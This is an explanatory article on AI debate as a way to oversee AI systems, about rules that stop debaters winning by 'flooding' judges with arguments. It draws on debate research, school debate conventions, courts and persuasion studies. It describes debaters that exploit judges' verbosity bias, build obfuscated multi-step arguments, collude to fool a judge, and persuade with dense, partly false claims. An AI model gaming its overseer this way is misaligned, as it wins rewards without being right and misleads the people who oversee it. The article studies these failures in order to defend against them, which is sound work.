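# Designing judging rules for AI debate that resist argument flooding

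## What is argument flooding, and how does an AI debate reach a verdict?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Two AI debaters argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. Developers can use the verdict as a reward when training the debaters, or as a check on an answer they already have. Argument flooding is an attempt to win a debate through the quantity of arguments rather than their merit. The flooding debater produces more points, words or steps than the opponent can answer or the judge can examine. Whether this works depends largely on the judging rules.

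*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method to address the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. Other tasks they cannot perform but can judge by watching, such as a robot doing a backflip. For still others, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even when it is fully explained, because the flaw is too subtle. An opposing system with an incentive to find that flaw might help the person judge the answer. Since the alleged flaw could be false, the first system needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until the judge knows enough to decide.

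"AI Safety via Debate" describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate never covers every relevant consideration, such as beaches, temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. It follows one line of dispute to a point the judge can settle. If both sides have picked their best moves, that line is evidence about all the arguments they didn't make. In an idealised mathematical version of the game, a judge can settle far harder questions than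 by checking answers directly.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, and flooding is one way it can fail.

### From argument to reward

In many recent experiments, a proposer gives an answer and a critic argues against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model this way on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model as judge. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The proposer answers eight and lists them from 2 to 19. The critic objects that the answer should be nine because the list leaves out 1, which no other number divides. In rebuttal, the proposer notes that a prime has exactly two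 divisors and that 1 has only one. The judge reads all three texts and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct.

Kenton and colleagues turned verdicts into rewards by sampling the judge's decision eight times and taking the average. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Reinforcement learning then makes the kind of text that scored well more likely. One model played both roles under different prompts, so it learned from both sides of every exchange.

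Now suppose the critic writes about the number 1 so confidently that it wins five votes. The critic scores 0.625 and the proposer 0.375, so training reinforces the critic's unwarranted confidence. The scores are calculated from the votes alone, without checking how many primes there are. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins more verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right more often.

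Debate formats differ in how strongly they encourage a critic to flood the judge with arguments. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, including the same one, so that neither has to defend a falsehood. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also lets the critic agree with the proposer. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the proposal, even if the proposal is correct. A critic facing a correct proposal can't win on the merits, and flooding is one of the few options it has left.

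### Training with debate, and checking with it

The 2018 proposal was to use debate in training. Once trained, the system can give its answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe this arrangement in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name. At deployment, they keep only the proposer's first response. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as its pressure trains the proposer to answer correctly.

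Flooding can exceed that tolerance. If a critic can win nearly every debate by volume alone, correct and incorrect proposals earn about the same reward, and the proposer learns little from it. Preliminary runs at Google DeepMind came close to this. Kenton and colleagues report that without a word limit, the critic's texts grew substantially longer and it won on almost all prompts. They then capped its length.

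Human attention is scarce in training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) explicitly counts how much of it a debate uses. The debaters predict what a human would say from what they already know, and only the judge's questions go to actual people. A debate can therefore be about a very long computation and still need only a bounded number of human judgements. That limit no longer holds if a debater can force the judge to look at more and more material.

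Debate can also be used for checking, when someone wants to decide whether to trust an answer they already have, or which of two rival answers to trust. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, without training the debaters or the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges answered before and after reading. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any prompted prior belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not statistically significant by conventional standards. The debaters wrote simultaneously, had three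 turns each, and were told to stay within 100 words a turn, so these results come from debates with little room for flooding.

Debate puts more pressure on a judge when it is used for training than when it is used as a one-off check. In a one-off check, the debaters flood only as much as they already tend to. Training repeats the contest many times with the same judge, so the debaters can learn to exploit even a slight preference for longer or busier arguments. Checking has a separate weakness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They suggest training models for debate first, then occasionally running full debates to catch bad behaviour.

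### Breadth, length and depth

In flooding by breadth, a debater raises many separate points. For example, a critic with one fair doubt about a proof might raise fifteen one-sentence objections. The proposer has room to answer only six, which leaves the judge unsure about the other nine. Outside AI, this tactic is popularly known as the Gish gallop, a term the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined in 1994 after the creationist debater Duane Gish.

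A critic can flood a debate by length with only one point. It might write six hundred words complaining that a correct solution skips a line of easy algebra, and the judge might mistake the length for thoroughness. This tendency to favour longer text regardless of its quality is called verbosity bias, and Kenton and colleagues blame it for the critic's early dominance in their experiment. Even with a length cap, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found critiques full of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw.

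The least familiar form of argument flooding uses depth. A debater breaks a false answer into two hundred smaller claims, or subclaims, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows the answer is false but cannot find the wrong subclaim, and a judge who tests a few subclaims finds no errors.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, encountered this problem with human debaters and named it the obfuscated argument problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none. The honest debater can prove that the conclusion is false but may not be able to say which of the two steps is false, because anyone who could do that reliably could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because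 the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more troubled by ordinary physics puzzles about icebergs and balls on strings, where they could build dishonest arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones.

A debater can easily build an argument flood without knowing which of its subclaims are false. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues for it, then repeats the procedure many times.

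### Why volume is cheap

Making a claim takes less effort than refuting or checking it. The programmer Alberto Brandolini's 2013 adage is that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video of false medical claims about COVID-19 that he estimated a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes.

Argument flooding can burden the opposing debater, the judge, or both. Fifteen one-line objections mostly burden the proposer, who needs a paragraph to answer each, while six hundred words of padding mostly burden the judge. A two-hundred-step argument burdens both. A rule that makes the work easier for one of them can make it harder for the other. For example, giving the proposer unlimited room to answer all fifteen objections is fair to the proposer but leaves the judge with far more to read.

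An argument that cites fewer papers can take much more work to check. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater asserts that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 assertions are false, and checking one at random exposes a falsehood about one time in four. Checking eleven at random would catch the debater more than 95% of the time. If the debater instead names only 50 papers, a single false assertion is enough to overturn the claim, and an opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

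Honest arguments can also be long, so length alone doesn't prove that a debater is flooding. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, the argument trees reached around 30 claims with less than half of each tree expanded. Kenton and colleagues concede that their word limits can keep a critic from saying enough, even when a fuller explanation might have helped the judge. A rule that penalizes length alone will therefore sometimes count against the side that is right.

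### What a judging rule decides

Li and colleagues describe a debate protocol as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. When considering flooding, it helps to sort these rules by what they determine: what counts towards the verdict, who must prove what, how much each side may say, and who speaks when.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019 and gives an unusually complete set of rules. The researchers began with free-text debates, but the dishonest debater could ignore questions, feign misunderstanding and steer attention away from weak spots, while the judge lost track of which objections still stood. They therefore required each side to make an argument of two to four claims. The claims and the statement they supported could total at most 250 characters, and each side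 had another 250 characters for objections. Both sides wrote simultaneously. The judge decided the debate on the final round, which concerned one narrow disputed claim, and was to assume that at least one debater never lied.

They also had a rule about burden of proof, the duty to establish a claim, which decides who loses if the judge stays unsure. If a debater could not show a flaw in the other's argument, the judge was to treat that argument as correct. This rule disposes of vague complaints, but it also lets a debater win by building an argument too large to search for flaws. The team identified this as the next problem they had to solve. Their tight character limits did not prevent it, because an argument can grow over many rounds while each round stays short.

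Barnes and colleagues wanted honest debaters to have a systematic advantage, and aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes per debate. To resist flooding, a judging rule must also let the correct side win without more effort than its opponent, whether the correct side is proposing or criticising. A rule that lets the correct side win only by working ten times as hard will fail in training, where both debaters are usually copies of one model with the same resources.

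### Competitive debate as a test bed

Students were debating under formal rules, before judges, long before anyone proposed that AI systems should. Tournaments are the longest-running test of such rules, with clever and ambitious competitors looking for loopholes. One group of AI researchers hired half of New York University's debate team for its human experiments, as a speaker recalls in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a presentation on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

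Debate tournaments select for skill, not truth. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied four international competitions where organisers assigned debaters to sides at random. The chief adjudicators aimed for motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and the adjudicators scored performance. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) also want judges to put aside their own view of the motion, and WSDC's *Judge Training* describes the model judge as a hypothetical "ordinary intelligent voter". Under those conditions the better team should win from either side, whereas AI debate needs the side with the right answer to win. Tournament experience is therefore weak evidence that a rule finds the right answer, but much better evidence of how determined speakers adapt to a rule. For example, when American school debaters were told that unanswered arguments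 would count against their opponents, they learned to talk extremely fast.

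## Why does counting unanswered arguments as conceded reward volume?

Many judges of American school debates accept an argument as true for the rest of the round if the other side never answers it. This habit is strongest in policy debate, where pairs of students argue over a plan of action, and Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one contest about values. Under this rule, even a weak argument can help a side win if the opponent runs out of time before reaching it.

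### The flow and the dropped argument

Judges in both styles keep a written record of the arguments, which debaters call the flow, usually with one column per speech. The judge gives each argument its own line and writes the opponent's answer beside it, so a dropped argument shows up as a gap. In *Judging Debate*, the National Speech & Debate Association, the largest American school league, tells judges to take these notes during speeches and review them before choosing a winner.

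The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for judges at an American tournament, states most plainly that an unanswered argument is "automatically considered true, even if you personally disagree with it." Debaters must answer at the first opportunity and cannot come back to a dropped argument later. Judges should also accept an argument that received only a poor answer. DebateDrills, a coaching company, teaches newcomers the same convention in its guide *101*.

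Under the handout's rules, a debater who drops an argument also loses only that argument, not the whole round. The side that made it has to restate it in every later speech, and judges ignore anything missing from the final speeches. Judges accept a dropped claim as true but still have to decide how much it matters. In a debate about repealing the death penalty, for example, the side defending executions might win the point that executions console victims' families and still lose, because the other side has shown that killing innocent people matters more.

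Debaters often sum up the convention as "silence is concession" and present it as an official rule. In the comments on Decorabilia's *LD mailbag* (2011), a post on a debate blog, one coach describes telling students to hold up the official rule sheet and point out that the phrase isn't there. Another commenter replies that both experienced and inexperienced judges in their area accept the convention anyway. The National Speech & Debate Association's current *Lincoln-Douglas Debate Ballot*, which includes judging instructions, requires debaters to engage with each other's major arguments but does not mention dropped arguments. Judges and students seem to learn the convention mostly from each other.

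### Why judges adopted it

Tournament organisers assign the sides, so a student may have to defend a position that the judge thinks is wrong. A judge who fills in missing rebuttals is in effect debating for one side. The association therefore tells judges to set aside their own views on the topic and their ideas about the best response to an argument. If a claim is false, the opponent must point that out.

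The National Forensic League, as it was known until 2014, once applied this principle even to fallacious arguments. Its *Competition Events Guide* (2011) barred policy judges from dismissing an argument as fallacious unless the opposing team had exposed the fallacy. The one exception was the closing affirmative speech, where judges could reject a fallacy they noticed themselves because the negative team had no speech left in which to object.

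The rule also forces the two sides to engage. Without it, a debater could ignore the opponent's best argument and give a polished speech about something else. In the beginners' textbook *Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, Halvorson and Koshy (2013) describe an equal "burden of clash" on both debaters, which requires each to address the other's position. A commenter on Decorabilia adds that if a debater may hold back an answer until the last speech, the opponent never gets to reply, though even a brilliant answer might have met a better rebuttal.

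These are good reasons, but they depend on silence being evidence of whether a point is true. If an opponent with plenty of time answers 19 out of 20 false points and only half the true ones, a true point is ten times as likely to go unanswered as a false one. A judge who began undecided can then reasonably put the chance that a dropped point is true at about 91%. If the same opponent faces a list too long to finish and answers from the top until time runs out, whether a point is dropped depends only on its place in the list. If they answer the most damaging points first, the dropped points are probably minor, but the flow will show them as conceded.

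### A worked example

Lincoln-Douglas debate gives each side 13 minutes of speaking time, in speeches of unequal length. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026), the affirmative opens for six minutes and the negative speaks for seven. The affirmative then replies for four minutes, the negative speaks for six, and the affirmative closes with three.

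Suppose the negative uses its seven minutes to make points at 20 seconds each. That comes to 21 points. The affirmative's four-minute reply, at 20 seconds an answer, covers 12 of them. The other nine count as conceded, whatever their merit. (A real negative speaker would spend part of the seven minutes attacking the affirmative's case, but those attacks need answers too.)

The negative can now restate all nine dropped points in a minute and a half, at ten seconds each, and spend the remaining four and a half minutes explaining why they decide the debate. The affirmative can't give new answers in its last speech, so it has three minutes to persuade the judge that nine statements presumed true don't matter.

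More generally, the number of dropped points is the attacker's time divided by the time each point takes, minus the replier's time divided by the time each answer takes. Small changes in pace make a large difference:

| Seconds per point | Seconds per answer | Points in 7 minutes | Answers in 4 minutes | Dropped points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 20 | 30 | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 42 | 12 | 30 |
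| 10 | 10 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| 60 | 30 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

When both debaters double their pace, the number of dropped points doubles from nine to 18, so the affirmative can't offset the negative's extra speed by matching it. If the negative stays at 20 seconds a point, the affirmative has to work 1.75 times as fast to answer every point.

One answer can sometimes deal with several points at once. Decorabilia gives the example of a debater who argues that private military firms are necessary because of their speed, flexibility, staffing and superior resources. Replying that the government could bring back the draft answers the staffing point and drops the other three, while arguing that the firms are morally abhorrent, and that morality outweighs practical need, answers all four. This approach works when the points share a weakness, so a debater who wants to flood an opponent can choose points that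 don't.

### What is a conceded point worth?

The result can change if the judge weighs a conceded point only by the reasons given for it. Suppose a fully proven point of ordinary importance is worth 1, the affirmative's own case is worth 5, and the affirmative defeated all 12 points it answered but dropped nine others. If the dropped points count in full, the negative wins 9 to 5. But a 20-second point has room for only a claim and perhaps one thin reason. If the judge values each dropped point at 0.2, the nine are worth 1.8 in total and the affirmative wins 5 to 1.8.

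League teaching supports this approach. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Competition Events Guide* (2014) requires debaters to explain why a claim is true (the warrant) and why it matters. Quoting an author who only asserts the claim doesn't count. Halvorson and Koshy ask students to imagine someone standing behind them who shouts "WHY?" after every claim. A judge can apply that test to a dropped argument without inventing a rebuttal for the other side. An opponent's failure to dispute an argument doesn't supply a reason that the debater never gave.

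Debaters should also prepare differently when judges weigh reasons. If every conceded point counts in full, the best point is the shortest one the judge will write down. Suppose instead that the judge gives a one-minute argument 0.8 and a 20-second one 0.2. In seven minutes, the negative can make seven of the longer arguments, worth 5.6 before any answers, or 21 of the short ones, worth 4.2. The negative does better with the seven developed arguments, which leaves the affirmative 34 seconds to answer each.

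The judge has to give no credit for a claim with no reason behind it. Even 0.1 for each five-second assertion would make seven minutes of assertions worth 8.4, and flooding would again be the best plan. Claims with thin reasons also add up. At 0.2 each, 26 dropped points would beat the affirmative's case in the example. If a judge weighs each point fairly and then adds up the results, a debater can still win by volume, though it takes more arguments.

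### How debaters adapted

By the 1990s, very fast delivery dominated the American debate circuit. Debaters call it spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading", and the fastest speak at around 350 words a minute, more than twice the pace of ordinary conversation. Spreading is worthwhile because an argument takes up one line on the flow whether the debater spent a minute on it or five seconds.

In the early 2000s, some former competitors complained that Lincoln-Douglas debate, which had begun partly as a refuge from this style, was adopting it. They described students reading out lists of trivial objections, written by coaches, in the hope that the opponent would drop one. They said some negative cases were built to exploit the fact that the affirmative's reply was three minutes shorter than the negative's first speech, and others ran so many long, convoluted chains of cause and effect that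 no single link got much scrutiny. These were the opinions of people who disliked the trend, and they gave no figures for how common it was. One of them still thought it fair to press a drop on an important point, and wanted judges to punish only cases designed to run the opponent out of time.

A student's question prompted the Decorabilia post. Some of the student's opponents ran three main arguments with three or four subpoints each, and judges who relied on the flow often voted on whichever subpoints the student had missed. The post's first suggestion, for a judge who can follow fast speech, was to speed up and answer every subpoint, even thinly. One commenter called this the easiest way to lose, because the opponent will develop the original argument in the next speech and dismiss the thin answer. Counting unanswered arguments as conceded thus encourages the replying side to be brief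 too, even when a fuller answer to fewer points would help the judge more.

Debaters can prepare some of their answers before the debate. Halvorson and Koshy advise students to write "blocks", which are sets of ready-made answers to common arguments, and to time each answer separately. Their sample block has three answers to a single claim about civil disobedience. They also recommend that debaters write answers in their own words where possible, since this cuts unnecessary phrases. This is sensible advice for a student with four minutes, but blocks help a flooder just as much as the person replying.

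Some people defend fast debating. One commenter on Decorabilia, who had started out in the slower style, came to think that spreading improves debates because each round contains more information and finer logical distinctions. On this view, the dropped-argument rule teaches students to work out which arguments matter and how they fit together, because they can't answer everything. The commenter conceded that bad fast debaters produce unclear, redundant and unsupported arguments, but said that bad slow debaters do too.

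This defence is also opinion, and it describes the rule's most favourable case. Choosing what to answer is a useful skill when the judge doesn't penalise debaters for skipping trivial points. But if the judge treats every skipped point as proven, debaters are choosing which false claims the judge will accept as true.

Some prominent tournaments also let students and coaches rank the judges and strike out those they didn't want. Critics argued that this removed the judges most likely to object to fast lists of small points. Developers of AI debate can prevent this by not giving the debaters any say in who judges them.

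### Letting the judge decide which drops matter

The National Forensic League's remedy was to give judges more discretion. In its 2011 guide, the league told Lincoln-Douglas judges to prefer quality and depth to "mere quantity", and to decide rounds on who had better resolved the central questions "rather than on insignificant dropped arguments". It had given similar advice as early as 2002. Under the 2011 guide, policy teams needed only to show that the balance of argument and evidence favoured them. They did not have to destroy every opposing argument, and they could ignore questions that nobody had shown to be relevant.

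The advice had limited reach. One commenter on Decorabilia had attended nine tournaments that year and found that only one used the league's rules. The judging instructions in the 2026 manual cover matters such as punctuality and conflicts of interest, but not dropped arguments.

Other organisers start from the judge's overall impression. The World Universities Debating Championship asks judges to weigh the arguments as an ordinary, informed listener would, much like the hypothetical voter that WSDC uses for school debates. NCFCA (2025), a Christian league in the United States, asks judges to decide who most persuaded them, considering, among other things, the reasoning, clarity and depth of the arguments. The league's newer Public Forum event is also aimed at a non-specialist "citizen judge". Such a judge can remain unpersuaded by nine weak arguments even if the other side answers none of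 them.

A ballot can also reward coverage without making any single omission decisive. On the Reagan Foundation's *Ronald Reagan Debate Series Ballot* (2025), judges score each debater from 1 to 5 on how many of the opponent's main arguments the debater addressed. A 5 requires successfully countering all of them. Trivial objections shouldn't affect the score, since only main arguments count, but a flooder can still gain by persuading the judge that a long list consists of main arguments.

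All of these approaches bring back the judge's bias. Suppose a judge already believes that the death penalty deters murder, and one side has dropped an argument about deterrence while the other has dropped one about wrongful convictions. If the rules say to disregard insignificant drops, the judge can call the first drop central and the second a side issue, perhaps sincerely. The losing side has little ground to object, because nobody can check an argument's significance against the flow. NCFCA admits that even experienced judges can disagree about who won a close round.

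That is a serious problem for a tournament, which rewards skill, but in AI debate a judge who knows that 1 is not a prime number should use that knowledge even if the proposer forgets to mention it. Discretion is harmful when the judge is confidently wrong. Averaging several votes from the same judge model, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it can't remove a mistaken belief that affects most of the votes.

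### How courts treat silence

American civil courts also have a dropped-argument rule. Under Rule 8(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant who must respond to an allegation and does not deny it is treated as admitting it, unless the allegation concerns the amount of damages. A plaintiff could in principle file hundreds of allegations and hope the defendant misses one.

The tactic works poorly because a denial takes almost no effort. The defendant usually has 21 days to respond and can answer most allegations with "denied". A defendant who doesn't know whether an allegation is true can say so, and the court treats that as a denial. The plaintiff still has to prove whatever the defendant denies. In a Lincoln-Douglas round, by contrast, a debater who answered 21 arguments with only "denied" would have answered each one poorly, and under the tournament handout they would all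 stand.

Courts can also refuse to accept a flood of arguments. Federal judges, particularly in the Eleventh Circuit in the south-eastern United States, reject "shotgun pleadings". In the most common kind, each claim repeats every allegation from the claims before it, so the last one contains the entire complaint. Others bury the claims in vague or irrelevant facts. The judges object that nobody can tell which facts are meant to support which claim. They normally order the plaintiff to rewrite the complaint before considering dismissing the case for good.

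AI debate could borrow the one-line denial that courts allow, so that a proposer facing fifteen objections could contest them all briefly and save its words for the important ones. None of the fifteen would count as true merely because the proposer lacked space. This would shift work from the proposer to the judge, who would have to assess objections that nobody had properly answered. A debater could also misuse the denial by contesting everything, including what is plainly true. One-line denials suit courts partly because a trial or a ruling on the evidence comes later, with far more time than an AI judge spends on a transcript.

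### What the rule would do to an AI judge

Suppose a developer tells a judge model to treat every unanswered objection as conceded. If a critic raises fifteen one-line objections to a correct solution and the proposer answers six, the judge must accept the other nine as true. The judge might then give the critic seven votes out of eight, which earns 0.875 under Kenton and colleagues' scoring. The critic would learn in training to write more objections and make them shorter.

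An AI judge might make the rule easier to exploit. Human judges miss some of what a very fast speaker says, and the league's Lincoln-Douglas ballot tells them to count only arguments they found clear and understandable. This limits spreading in practice. A language model reads a transcript, where the fortieth objection is as legible as the first. If the developer has it list every objection and mark which ones were answered, it will produce a more complete flow than most people could, and a critic can get credit for every objection left unanswered.

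Kenton and colleagues' judge decides only whether the final answer is correct, so an unanswered objection matters only to the extent that it changes the judge's mind about the answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues came closer to the tournament rule by having judges accept any argument in which the opponent could not show a flaw. But each argument had at most four claims, and there was equal room for objections, so a debater who didn't respond to a claim had probably found nothing wrong with it. That inference isn't safe for the 21 points in the Lincoln-Douglas example.

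A developer who wants the benefits of the rule could therefore make it conditional. The judge would treat a dropped point as undisputed only if the opponent had enough room to answer it, and would then weigh it by the reason given for it. A bare assertion would get no weight. The proposer would still have to answer serious objections, but nine one-line complaints would no longer count as established facts just because they went unanswered.

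A judge model may count unanswered arguments as conceded even if its prompt doesn't tell it to, because it may have learned the rule from advice to debaters and judges, which is common on the web. Developers can test for this by giving the judge the same correct answer with three trivial objections unanswered, then with nine, and checking whether its verdict changes.

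## Do judges favour volume even when no rule tells them to?

A judge who ignores the dropped-argument rule and weighs every objection on its merits will still make mistakes, and each extra objection gives the judge another chance to make one. Suppose the judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting each bad objection, and one accepted objection is enough to defeat an answer. A correct answer then loses 10% of the time against one bad objection. Against ten, it survives only if the judge rejects them all, which happens about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so it loses about 65% of the time.

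Volume also narrows the gap between how often wrong and correct answers lose, and training depends on that gap. Suppose the judge recognises a genuine flaw 80% of the time and accepts a false objection 10% of the time. If critics raise one objection each, wrong answers lose 80% of the time and correct ones 10%, a difference of 70 percentage points. If critics always raise ten, and one of the ten is genuine when the answer is wrong, wrong answers lose 92% of the time and correct ones 65%, a difference of 27 points.

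### When the judge's mistakes are related

The 65% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent, meaning that falling for one objection makes the judge no more likely to fall for the next. Real errors tend to cluster. A judge who can't follow a proof may accept many bad objections to it, while one who understands it accepts hardly any. The middle column below shows a judge who is lost on one question in five, accepting 40% of bad objections there and 2.5% elsewhere, which still averages 10%.

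| Bad objections | Independent errors | Judge lost on one question in five | Judge accepts all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% | 10% |

The last column describes a critic who rewords one misconception ten times. The repetition gains nothing, because the judge either shares the misconception or doesn't. But if the critic made ten different objections, and each fooled the judge on a different tenth of questions, together they would defeat every correct answer. Training against a single judge gives a critic an incentive to find objections of that kind.

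The critic may also run out of plausible objections. If the first objection succeeds 10% of the time and each later one half as often as the one before, ten independent objections defeat a correct answer only 19% of the time. Developers can make plausible objections scarcer. The prompts in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* forbid arguments about a program's speed or memory use and protect any reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem, so each new objection has to allege another error in the output.

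Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even as the panels grew. Shared misconceptions among the models would explain this, though the experiments don't establish the cause.

### Do people count arguments?

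The calculation so far assumes only that the judge is fallible. Some readers may also treat the number of arguments as evidence in itself. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) explain in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people may learn a rule of thumb that length implies strength if they have found that strong cases usually come with long, detailed arguments. They cite an experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984), which compared messages containing three and nine arguments.

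Petty and Cacioppo had students read an editorial promoting a campus policy. They varied the number of arguments, the strength of the arguments, and how much the policy mattered to the reader. According to a summary from the Rotman School of Management, students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. For students with more at stake, the effect of adding arguments depended on how strong the arguments were.

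Other experiments complicate this. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave readers either two or six arguments and told some that they would later discuss the topic, and others that they would discuss a different one. Readers who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments. For the others, the number of arguments made no significant difference, but the communicator's likeability did. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later test in which students were allowed to vote on their own final exam questions, to make sure that they cared. Nine arguments of moderate quality were no more persuasive overall than three.

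So inattentive readers don't always judge by the number of arguments, and attentive ones sometimes respond to a larger number because the extra arguments are good. The Rotman summary also describes a mock trial, which is closer to a debate because both sides argued. The prosecution and the defence each presented one, four or seven arguments, and each side did better when it presented more.

### When weak points backfire

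Speakers are often warned that a weak point spoils a strong one, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, studied this effect in the lists of side effects read out in American drug adverts. According to Smith School of Business' *Art of persuasion*, people who saw both the major and the minor side effects of a sleeping aid judged the drug less severe overall than people who saw only the major ones.

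This makes sense if people average the arguments instead of adding them up. But a simple average can't explain all the results in *The paradox of argument strength*. In its four experiments on political and health topics, weak arguments reduced the effect of a strong one, but moderately good arguments increased it.

An average that includes the reader's starting opinion fits both findings. Suppose the reader starts at 0, which counts as one item in the average. A strong argument worth 0.8 brings the reader to 0.4. Adding a moderate argument worth 0.6 raises the average to 0.47, while adding a weak one worth 0.2 lowers it to 0.33. An extra argument helps whenever it is worth more than the current average.

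Weak arguments help a speaker who has no strong ones, because that speaker has made very little impression on the reader. One argument worth 0.2 brings the reader to 0.1, and nine of them bring the reader to 0.18. The gain is small and can never pass 0.2. A critic attacking a correct answer usually has only weak arguments, so the dilution effect does little to deter that critic. It can also hurt an honest proposer who adds lesser points to a sound proof.

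The effect is also unreliable. *When Less is More* tested it on legal reasoning and AI regulation, found signs of it in a first study and failed to replicate them in a second. It also depends on the judge averaging the arguments into an overall impression. A judge who looks for one fatal objection doesn't do this, so adding nine poor objections wouldn't weaken a fatal one.

### Dense claims in conversation

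The largest body of evidence on volume comes from conversations with AI systems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

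The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When OpenAI's GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than a source of persuasiveness, because telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

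One part of the experiment resembles small-scale debate training. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it pick the most promising of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, but it also added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nobody had told the selecting model to favour long lists of facts, but it learned to do so from records of what had persuaded people.

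A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. Even after coaching, the debaters trailed by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and typing speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead disappeared. Because the AI's replies became both shorter and slower, this result can't show which change mattered more. But persuasion was more closely tied to the number of claims than to the number of words.

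The participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In both experiments, people talked to one persuader about policy questions that had no correct answer, and there was no opponent to expose false claims. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with both an opponent and a correct answer. Language models debated who committed the crime in short detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias and asked 369 people for a verdict, with a cash bonus for getting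 it right.

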